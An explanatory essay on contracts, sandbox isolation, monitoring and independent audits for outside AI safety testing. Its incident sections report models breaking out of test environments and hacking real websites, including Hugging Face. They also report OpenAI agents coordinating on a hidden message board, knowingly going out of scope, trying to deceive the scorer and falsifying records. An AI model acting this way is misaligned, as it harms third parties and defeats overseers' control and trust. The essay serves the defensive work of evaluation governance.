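In 2019 Iowa's State Court Administration hired the firm Coalfire Labs to test its courts' physical and network security, KrebsOnSecurity reported. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the two testers had permission to physically test five locations. The written rules let them pick locks if they did no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

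On 11 September Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered the closed Dallas County Courthouse. The client had not told law enforcement about the test because it was meant to show how officers normally responded. According to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), six officials from two agencies questioned the men, confirmed who had hired them and told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and decided within a minute to jail them. They spent about 20 hours in custody on burglary charges, with bail set at $100,000. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them on 30 January 2020.

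Diaz was the testers' lawyer, so his account of the sheriff's behaviour is one-sided. But his description of the case as a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's judicial branch points to the fault in the arrangement. The state had authorised a break-in at a county building without the county's agreement, although it could give permission only for what it controlled.

Officers turned up because the county didn't know about the test, but that doesn't fully explain the arrest, since by then six officials had checked the men's story. NIST advises clients to make sure security guards can verify a tester's identity through a contact or a document. That kind of check satisfied the first officers but not the sheriff, because proof that the state had hired the men didn't answer his objection. The state could have asked one senior county official for consent beforehand and still kept the test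 a surprise to everyone on duty.

The case ended after more than six years, when the testers agreed on 21 January 2026 to drop their lawsuit against the county and the sheriff in return for $600,000. De Mercurio and Wynn wrote that the settlement confirmed that their work was authorised. But the lawsuit ended without a ruling, so the settlement did not establish whether the state's permission was enough. The state judicial branch, which had given that permission, was immune from suit. Diaz accuses it of distancing itself from the testers after the arrest.

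A vendor can protect itself by requiring its client to show that it controls each system in scope, and to defend the vendor's staff if the client turns out not to control one. For an AI test, the contract should also list targets by network address. Irregular's invented company had the same name as a real website, so a scope that gave only the name would have described both. Neither Irregular nor any of its clients could have authorised an attack on the real website.

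### Isolation, safeguards and keys

"No internet access" can mean that the model has no web browser, or that the network blocks every connection to the outside. A contract should specify which meaning applies, which machines it covers and who must check. Anthropic's rules now define isolation fairly tightly. By default, the test environment's only outside connection should be to the API the vendor uses to reach the model.

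The same rules require someone to verify this before every evaluation, but do not specify whether that is the vendor or Anthropic. Since the rules are addressed to vendors, the vendor presumably does it. If so, Anthropic still relies on the vendor's word, as it did before July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, the law firm Saul Ewing advises companies to make AI suppliers show that their containment works and not to rely on safety filters alone.

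Anthropic also wants vendors to have the model test its own sealed environment. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People watch closely, and the test ideally takes place inside a second sealed environment. This would help against previously unknown flaws like the one OpenAI's models used to break out of a sealed environment in the Hugging Face case. A much simpler check is enough to find an open connection.

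Anthropic wants vendors to run the escape tests at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, but Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for a whole set of evaluations. A lab that adds these tests without extending its deadline encourages the vendor to skip some of them. The contract could avoid this by starting the evaluation period only after the environment has passed the tests.

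Anthropic also requires that the exercise have a solution. If the target is offline, a model may look for another way to finish, as happened in several of the summer's incidents. Prompts must also state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false.

#### What the vendor is given

The contract should identify the model version and list the safeguards that are off. The Anthropic models in the first three Irregular incidents ran without the filters and monitoring used in a public release but kept their safety training. Some testers also receive a "helpful-only" model, which will answer any request. A vendor that expects a model to refuse the worst actions might contain it less securely than one that refuses nothing.

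Anthropic maintains that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in those incidents. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this claim without the logs. If the claim is right, turning the safeguards off left the isolation of the test environment as almost the only protection. A contract could require the lab to see proof that the environment is sealed before it gives the vendor the unprotected model.

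The contract needs a separate clause on credentials. Anthropic requires vendors to keep the keys that give access to its models outside the test environment, so the model cannot read them. The contract can also set an expiry date and a spending limit for each key. Thieves ran up about $600,000 of use on METR's stolen key, and a spending limit would have reduced the damage however the key was stolen.

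### Monitoring, stopping and giving notice

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now requires continuous monitoring of a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor has to be given the scope of the exercise, and it should alert a person and end the run if the model leaves that scope.

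The contract has to establish which firm's employee receives the alert and whether someone will be on duty to read it at night, since one of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 34 hours. Each firm also needs the power to stop a test without the other's agreement, because either may notice a problem first.

Stopping may be expensive for a vendor with a three-day deadline. OpenAI's rule against linking payment to results doesn't solve this, because a vendor who gets full payment for a bad result can still lose money by delivering late. If the lab pays for time lost to a reasonable stop, the vendor's engineer has less reason to put off stopping.

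The parties should also agree on when a test may restart. After its own incident, the UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations until it had made three changes. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, the institute announced that it could resume most of its work but acknowledged that more remained to be done.

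#### A deadline for warnings

Many commercial contracts require a supplier to report an incident within a fixed time of discovering it, such as 24 hours. This would have helped very little in Anthropic's case. Nobody noticed anything for months, and the company sent its notices three days after identifying the first three incidents, so a 24-hour rule would have saved only two days.

A deadline for reading the logs would have saved much more time. If the contract had required someone to check all outside traffic within a week of each run, the April victim might have received its warning about three months earlier. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* makes a similar point about evidence, calling logs that nobody queries "archaeology".

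The law firm also advises companies to ask whether their agreements with AI suppliers require notice of incidents that begin at a vendor, even one they have no contract with. That may work for a large customer of Anthropic or OpenAI, but the owner of a small website has no agreement with either and has never heard of the vendor. To cover such owners, the lab and the vendor would have to promise each other to warn anyone a test harms. The person harmed could not normally enforce that promise, but the lab could.

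Confidentiality terms can make it harder for a vendor to warn outsiders affected by a test. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published make an unreleased model's output confidential, which appears to include a record of that model breaking into a website. The excerpts allow disclosures required by a law or court but contain no exception for voluntarily warning an outsider. The full agreements may have one, and OpenAI reported that the third parties affected by Irregular's test had been notified. A sentence in the contract explicitly allowing such warnings would remove any doubt. Anthropic's published rules have a similar gap, since they require an alert to a person during the run but set no deadline for telling Anthropic or an affected outsider.

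### Subcontractors and records

A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose the lab's conditions on its own subcontractors. The National Law Review recommends that customers of AI vendors also keep the right to approve subcontractors and to be told about changes. Without these terms, a lab's ban on storing transcripts on personal laptops might bind the vendor but not the subcontractor's staff who do the work.

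Flow-down clauses pass on only the conditions that the lab wrote. Passing down an inadequate rule would not have improved the weak screening at many of the vendors on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The subcontractor must also be able to afford to comply. Each firm in the chain takes a share of the fee, so the firm with the most people to screen may have the least money to screen them.

OpenAI and Anthropic give some testers zero data retention, which removes evidence that an investigation would need. A contract could let the vendor keep the records under seal for a fixed period and let the lab open them if there is an incident.

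Irregular wants labs and vendors to set up a framework for sharing transcripts before they need one. This is sensible, since lawyers on either side may advise against sharing anything once a lawsuit looks likely. The framework should also cover third parties' data. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a company that had no part in the test, and an ordinary confidentiality clause, written to protect the lab and the vendor, may not cover such data. The parties could agree in advance to restrict access to it, read only enough to identify the owner, and delete it when the owner no longer needs it as evidence.

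### Paying for damage

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) describes how customers and vendors argue over indemnities when a vendor uses AI to produce work. The customer argues that the vendor chose the AI and was best placed to check its output. The vendor replies that the customer's own inputs may have caused an error.

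In safety testing, the lab supplies the model and the vendor supplies the environment it runs in. If the model breaks into a real company's systems, the lab can blame the vendor for the open connection, and the vendor can blame the lab's model for the attack. Both would have had a case in the Irregular incidents, so a clause making "the party at fault" pay would not have settled which of them that was. A clearer contract would make the vendor responsible for any failure of isolation, whatever the model then did, and the lab responsible for any damage its model does after breaking out of an environment that had passed the agreed checks.

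The contract can also limit how much the vendor has to pay. Suppose it caps liability at the vendor's $300,000 fee, and a break-in costs an outside company $2 million. If the lab compensates the company in full, it can recover at most $300,000 from the vendor and must pay the other $1.7 million itself. A small vendor could not pay the rest even without a cap, so labs may require it to carry insurance. Saul Ewing advises companies to check whether their policies cover the behaviour of autonomous systems, escapes from a test environment and damage to other people's infrastructure. An insurer that wrote its policy with human hackers in mind might dispute claims for any of these.

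### Who decides what a tester may publish

One of the contract excerpts OpenAI has published lets a tester use its work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial and reveals no confidential information. The tester must also get OpenAI's written approval of the text before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for an answer.

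The broad definition of confidential information covers any work that a tester produces with a "non-public" model, one that OpenAI has not released by the proposed date of publication. The definition includes individual versions and snapshots, so releasing a model does not automatically allow a tester to publish results from an earlier version. A helpful-only version may never be released. Another excerpt is less restrictive. Its confidentiality terms end after two years, except for trade secrets, and do not cover non-commercial research on the public version.

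OpenAI has good reasons to want some control over what testers publish. A report on a biology test could reveal which steps the model helped with, and a report on hacking could describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. The tester may have seen plans for an unannounced product. The tester may also have made a mistake, which a lab that knows how its model was set up can often correct before it spreads. Without these protections, a lab might give outsiders less access, so they would learn less. OpenAI points to published reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as evidence that its reviews do not prevent publication.

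OpenAI approved all of those reports, so readers can't tell from them how many reports it delayed or refused, or what testers left out because they expected an objection. The company under test has an interest in the result, and could withhold approval of an unfavourable report until after a launch, when fewer people would read it. If the terms were secret, the tester could not explain the delay. METR was at least able to tell readers that its GPT-5 report had needed OpenAI's approval.

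The case for secrecy supports a narrower clause than the one OpenAI published. A lab could have 30 days to request the removal of specific material, such as attack instructions and trade secrets, and could publish a reply if it disagreed with the findings. The tester would always be free to disclose that it had removed something and whether its overall conclusion had changed. OpenAI has already handled disagreement in a similar way. When outside experts reviewed its tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

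A lab can also agree to relax its limits on sharing information. For METR's investigation of the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with the investigators, who also received access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks and could be extended only if both parties agreed.

### What European banks must put in writing

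European financial firms cannot leave most of these matters to negotiation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, governs how they manage the risk of computer failures, including failures at their suppliers. Article 30 lists terms their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. DORA doesn't apply to a lab that hires a testing vendor, but a bank that depends on a cloud company has a similar problem because it can't see most of what the supplier does and must answer to others when the supplier fails.

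The parties must allocate their rights and duties clearly in one written document, as Advisera's *Article 30* sets out in full. The contract must describe the service, specify where the supplier will provide it and, for important functions, state whether the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. The supplier must help during an incident at no extra cost or at a price fixed beforehand, so the two firms don't have to negotiate the price while they are dealing with it.

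Contracts for critical or important functions must also give the bank, anyone it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", which the supplier's other contracts may not limit. They must include an exit plan that gives the bank enough time to move to another supplier. Labs that share one testing vendor might find it hard to switch, because few firms can build such tests.

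An audit can expose other clients' secrets. If OpenAI inspected all of Irregular's logs, for example, it might learn about an unreleased Google model. Article 30 allows the parties to agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights. An independent auditor could examine the whole platform and give each lab only the findings that concern it. For very small financial firms, the article lets an independent body carry out the inspections, but the supplier appoints that body. Copying this arrangement would be risky for a lab, since a vendor that chooses its own inspector may prefer a lenient one.

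Small testing organisations may struggle to satisfy all these terms. A non-profit with a few dozen staff can't receive inspectors from several labs every quarter and still do much testing. A lab that disliked its findings could also use strict security terms to shut it out. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, recommends shared technical, procedural and contractual controls and warns labs not to let security concerns impede evaluations critical to safety. With one common set of terms, a vendor could pass one inspection and show the result to all its clients.

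### Assigning the duties in a hacking test

Suppose a lab hires a vendor to run 2,000 hacking exercises on a new model over three days, with the model's safeguards off and no internet access. The two firms could attach the following table to their contract. It assigns each control to one party and requires the other to verify it.

| Control | Performed by | Verified by | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
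| List every target's address and check that invented names have no real owner | Vendor | Lab, by repeating the searches | Dated list and search results |
| Get written permission from the owner of any real system in scope | Lab | Vendor | Signed permission |
| Record the model version and which safeguards are off | Lab | Vendor, with a few agreed requests | Settings and the model's replies |
| Try to reach the internet from every machine before each batch of runs | Vendor | Lab, with its own probe | Both sets of results, with times |
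| Keep model keys outside the environment, with an expiry date and spending limit | Vendor | Lab, from its usage records | Key register and usage log |
| Show that each exercise has a solution inside the scope | Vendor | Lab, on a sample | Working solutions |
| Watch for any outside connection except the one to the model | Vendor | Lab, by setting off a harmless alarm | Alarm log |
| Stop all runs after a confirmed alarm | Vendor | Lab, in a rehearsal | Time from alarm to stop |
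| Report an incident to the lab and to anyone it has harmed | Vendor | Lab, by contacting those affected | Copies of the notices |
| Keep transcripts and network logs for a year | Vendor | Lab, by requesting some at random | The requested records |

The check in the fourth row would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment before the first run. A small program on each machine tries to load several outside addresses, and the batch starts only if every attempt fails. The alarm in the seventh row is a backup that would sound when a model first connected to an outside system. The name check in the first row could have prevented only the attacks on the website that shared the invented company's name.

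The lab's probe is useful only if it is independent of the vendor's. If each probe misses one open connection in 20, and they miss different ones, both will fail together about once in 400 cases:

1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400

If the lab only reads the vendor's results, the figure stays at one in 20. It also stays there if both firms run the same program, because both will miss the same faults. For example, a probe that tries only web pages might not detect that a machine can still reach the internet by another route.

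A lab can do most of the checks in the table even if it hired the vendor because it lacks the skill to build such environments. Trying to open a web page from inside one takes very little skill, and most of the other checks only require the lab to repeat a search, request a file or set off an alarm. If the lab skips its probe, the record will have an empty space next to the lab's name, and neither firm can later claim it thought the other was running the probe.

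The fourth row would have to change for tests that need the internet, as the British institute's did. The vendor would list the outside services the model may use, block the rest and confirm that the blocks work. For unreleased models, Anthropic first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The seventh and eighth rows would provide the evidence for this, so the rehearsal would have to happen before the lab agreed to open the connection.

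## How vendors and labs are checked

A contract can give a lab the right to audit its vendor, but outsiders rarely learn whether the lab used that right. They must also rely on what the lab says about its own models unless someone else has examined them. One kind of check addresses the first problem, another addresses the second, and a third covers the evaluators.

| Check | What the examiner looks at | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who sees the result |
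|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor inspection | The vendor's test environment, logs, security and staff screening | The lab, or the vendor if it hires its own auditor | The lab or the vendor | The lab, and other clients if the vendor shares the report |
| Lab review | The lab's claims about its models and safeguards, or an incident | Usually the lab | The lab, a donor or a government | The lab, then the public if the terms allow it |
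| Evaluator approval | A testing organisation's competence, security and conflicts of interest | The law or a standards scheme | Usually the applicant, through fees | The public, as a list of approved organisations |

### Inspecting a vendor

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Irregular's test environment, where Anthropic's models were taking hacking tests that spring, had no such block. Anthropic later wrote that the effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had blocked outbound traffic on its own clusters but did not check whether its vendor had done the same.

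Labs also make similar mistakes. When Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

A lab with dozens of suppliers can't inspect all of them in person. Many buyers of technology services accept an accountant's report instead. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 report, which follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor chooses and pays the accounting firm, describes its own system and lists its controls, such as how quickly it cancels the passwords of people who leave. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Clients can normally read the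 report under a non-disclosure agreement.

#### What a carve-out leaves out

Most vendors depend on other firms, and a SOC 2 report can treat those firms in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also tests the other firm's controls, which requires that firm's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the vendor names the service it buys and the controls it assumes the other firm has. The accountant checks how the vendor supervises the other firm, for example whether the vendor reads that firm's audit report, but doesn't test the other firm's controls.

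Suppose a staffing vendor has 200 employees and uses a subcontractor with 5,000 contract workers. A report that carves out the subcontractor could correctly find that the vendor screens all its employees, but it would cover only about 4% of the people who can use the lab's unfiltered model. Anthropic found weak screening at many of the vendors on its feedback platforms, and a clean report of this kind would not have revealed weak screening at those vendors' subcontractors.

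Carve-outs are reasonable for a large cloud company, which can't admit every customer's accountant and publishes its own audit reports. A small recruiting firm may have no report, so the lab should ask for one or insist on the inclusive method.

The vendor also decides which systems the audit covers. A security firm could have its email and laptops audited and leave out the machines on which it runs hacking tests. Even if it includes them, accountants test samples, which may never include an environment that the vendor sets up in two or three days for a new model. A SOC 2 report is still useful evidence about passwords, backups and staff turnover, and four labs can share its cost, but it can't replace a probe of the network before each test.

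### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test on ExploitGym. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test's hacking challenges, and an estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. The agents had no direct internet connection and could install software only through Artifactory, a package repository on OpenAI's network (OpenAI, 2026). They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online.

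Unlike in the Irregular incidents, the models had to break out. They also cooperated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used Artifactory as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any challenge. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they tried to learn how to fool it.

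Some agents looked for records of earlier ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed online. The next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release unrelated data, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was out of scope, but thought it would help the group. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had not known that its agents were responsible for an attack. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

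#### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its key findings and identify ways to prevent another incident. OpenAI also brought in three researchers from AI safety organisations: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They examined the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August.

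The three spent six days at OpenAI and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 of model use the analysis required.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen because they contained signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to identify who wrote each one. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good way to test whether a company has handed over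 a fair sample, and the investigators could not have done it on the first visit.

In July, OpenAI reported that the models went to Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program, since many already had the flag or knew that their task was impossible. A lab that thinks its models wanted answers might simply move the answers somewhere safer, but if the models wanted to deceive the scorer, the lab also has to look at how it trains and grades them.

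#### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, whether they had concealed it, and whether ExploitGym had encouraged it. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation, the full extent of the security breach, and how training had produced this behaviour.

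The review also covered a limited period. It formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 July or later. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the review period ended.

The investigators couldn't question the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down and told them that its own researchers had no access either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used this model. The investigators reported that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

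The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had AI agents read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. At least 96 transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

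Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called the tools used for this work "super, super unreliable". The investigators largely agreed, but could not have finished in the time available without the tools. A second model from another company would have been a useful check, because it would have been less likely to share the first model's blind spots.

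The investigators posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, where readers objected to its scope and to OpenAI's control over the text. One reader pointed out that OpenAI could decline to invite the investigators next time. The same reader also argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", which goes too far, because the investigators contradicted part of OpenAI's account and described the limits of their work at length.

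### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic more often than OpenAI, because Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports and asks outsiders to comment on them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make, and published both versions with a list of the differences, so readers could see what Anthropic had changed in response to criticism.

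#### October: the risk of misaligned models

On 20 October METR published its review of the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on whether misaligned models might cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the report's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and reported that these did not alter its conclusions.

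METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the same safeguards would provide less reassurance as models become more capable.

METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public Risk Report. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Anthropic could therefore leave METR's review unredacted without readers seeing all the evidence behind it.

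#### November: the missing evidence

METR had much greater access for its next assessment, and drew on extensive internal data and a private version of the Risk Report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

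Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and to state its main conclusions. It also published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That is a serious reason, because details of how a company has accelerated its research could help a competitor do the same, and faster competition is one of the dangers such an assessment is supposed to measure. But according to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. An outside expert might have interpreted the evidence differently. METR's table lists the kinds of evidence that are missing, but readers can't weigh that evidence for themselves.

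Anthropic could show the full version to a second evaluator or a government institute and let it publish only whether it agreed with METR. This would reveal no more to competitors if the second evaluator or institute kept the full version confidential.

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's August document had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

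#### Has METR reviewed the July incidents?

METR does not appear to have published its planned review of Claude's break-ins through Irregular's test environment. Anthropic announced the plan on 31 August and confirmed on 9 September that it had signed an agreement. The agreement's initial term was eight weeks, so if it had started by 9 September, it would have ended by 4 November unless extended.

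On 5 December METR's home page featured the Hugging Face investigation and the November assessment, but no report on the Irregular incidents. The page shows only selected work, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the report had not been published. Neither party has publicly explained the delay. The planned review has already been useful, since Anthropic found the January incident while preparing for it.

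Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines Mythos 5's conduct in the British institute's own test, where the internet connection was deliberate. It is not the missing review, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic published it on 23 October, alongside an independent report posted on the institute's website.

### Whether METR is independent

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into each one. Its redaction rights were broader in the November assessment, when it could redact anything that was not public.

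Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. METR has similar access but less authority. Examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can publish criticism, but Anthropic can end the arrangement.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no lasting authority and too many personal ties to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges notes that under the rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would generally have a conflict of interest.

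METR nevertheless published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May, October and November, so these ties have not made it a reliable supporter. Its dependence is more likely to affect which subjects it gets to examine, because even a completely honest investigator can't investigate a question that the lab excludes.

METR refuses payment for its independent assessments, which removes one common conflict of interest. But relying on a lab's invitation can create a similar conflict, because an evaluator known for harsh reports might lose the access it needs to do assessments.

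*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out Anthropic's own criteria, which are that evaluators should hold no equity in the lab and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, so Accenture has a commercial interest in the lab's success that METR does not have.

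Evaluators can also create security risks, since every outsider with access gives thieves another target. Someone stole METR's model key, and an attacker tried and failed to get in through a connection point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Evaluators who work in the lab's offices on its equipment pose less risk because less material leaves the building, but they also depend more on the lab.

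### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor approved by the regulator, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new rules. For two years, they assigned auditors to the selected plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for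 accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine airborne particles. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which honest errors would be unlikely to produce.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the improvement. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings varied). Most of the reduction came from the most polluting plants.

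#### What would work for AI testing

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Labs could pay into a fund in proportion to the computing power they use, and a public body could pay evaluators from it. This would help commercial vendors most, because they depend on labs for repeat business. It would do little for METR, which already refuses fees. The fund would also have to guarantee access to the models, or a lab could punish a critical evaluator by withholding it.

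Random assignment is harder for AI testing than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of approved auditors, because few organisations can test a frontier model. If only four firms can run a hacking test and two of them already work for the lab, drawing lots between the other two gives little protection. The lab would also have to trust a firm it had not chosen with an unreleased model. The scheme could begin with work that more organisations can do, such as checking how well a chatbot protects children.

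Repeat checks suit simple facts. An inspector can connect to a vendor's machine and see whether it reaches the internet, much as an engineer can return to a chimney. They work less well for rare events. If someone had reread a random fifth of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six break-ins would have been

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

That is fairly good, but it would have meant reading about 28,000 transcripts and recognising the break-in. A person couldn't read that many in a reasonable time, and an AI reader might miss the break-in, as one of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident.

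Tests of a model's behaviour are also hard to reproduce. A second evaluator needs the same instructions, the same surrounding software and the same version of the model, which the lab may have replaced by then. Even with all three, the model may answer differently. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, according to EconoTimes.

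The factories also had to meet a legal limit, and a regulator could penalise them, so an honest audit could have consequences. AI evaluators have no comparable limit for most of what they measure. The experiment also changed several rules at once, so it can't show whether central payment or repeat checks would have worked alone. No similar evidence shows that AI evaluators invent results. A narrow question or a softened conclusion is the more likely danger, and repeating a measurement would not reveal either.

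### Proposals for auditing labs

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Aidan Homewood and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer check whether a lab follows its own published safety rules. It considers who might do the review, what records they could see and how much the lab should publish, and offers minimal and more ambitious versions of each. A lab with weak rules could pass easily, but reviews could begin at once, without a long dispute over common standards. Checking a lab against its own list of risks also does not reveal what the list leaves out, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms, which the February Risk Report overlooked.

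*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) goes further, calling for auditors to use confidential information to verify a lab's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits but does not intend to carry them out itself.

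Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2 requires deeper access and a wider look at the organisation. The two higher levels are meant to hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors, and AAL-4 involves continuous verification. Auditors have not yet developed some of the methods that these two levels require. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

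The levels are useful because "independently audited" can mean very different things. METR's October review, which was based on one document, and the Hugging Face investigation, which had six days and seven questions, are probably closest to AAL-1. An embedded team that can follow up its own questions is closer to AAL-2. Neither kind of review could rule out determined deception by the lab, and METR did not claim to have done so.

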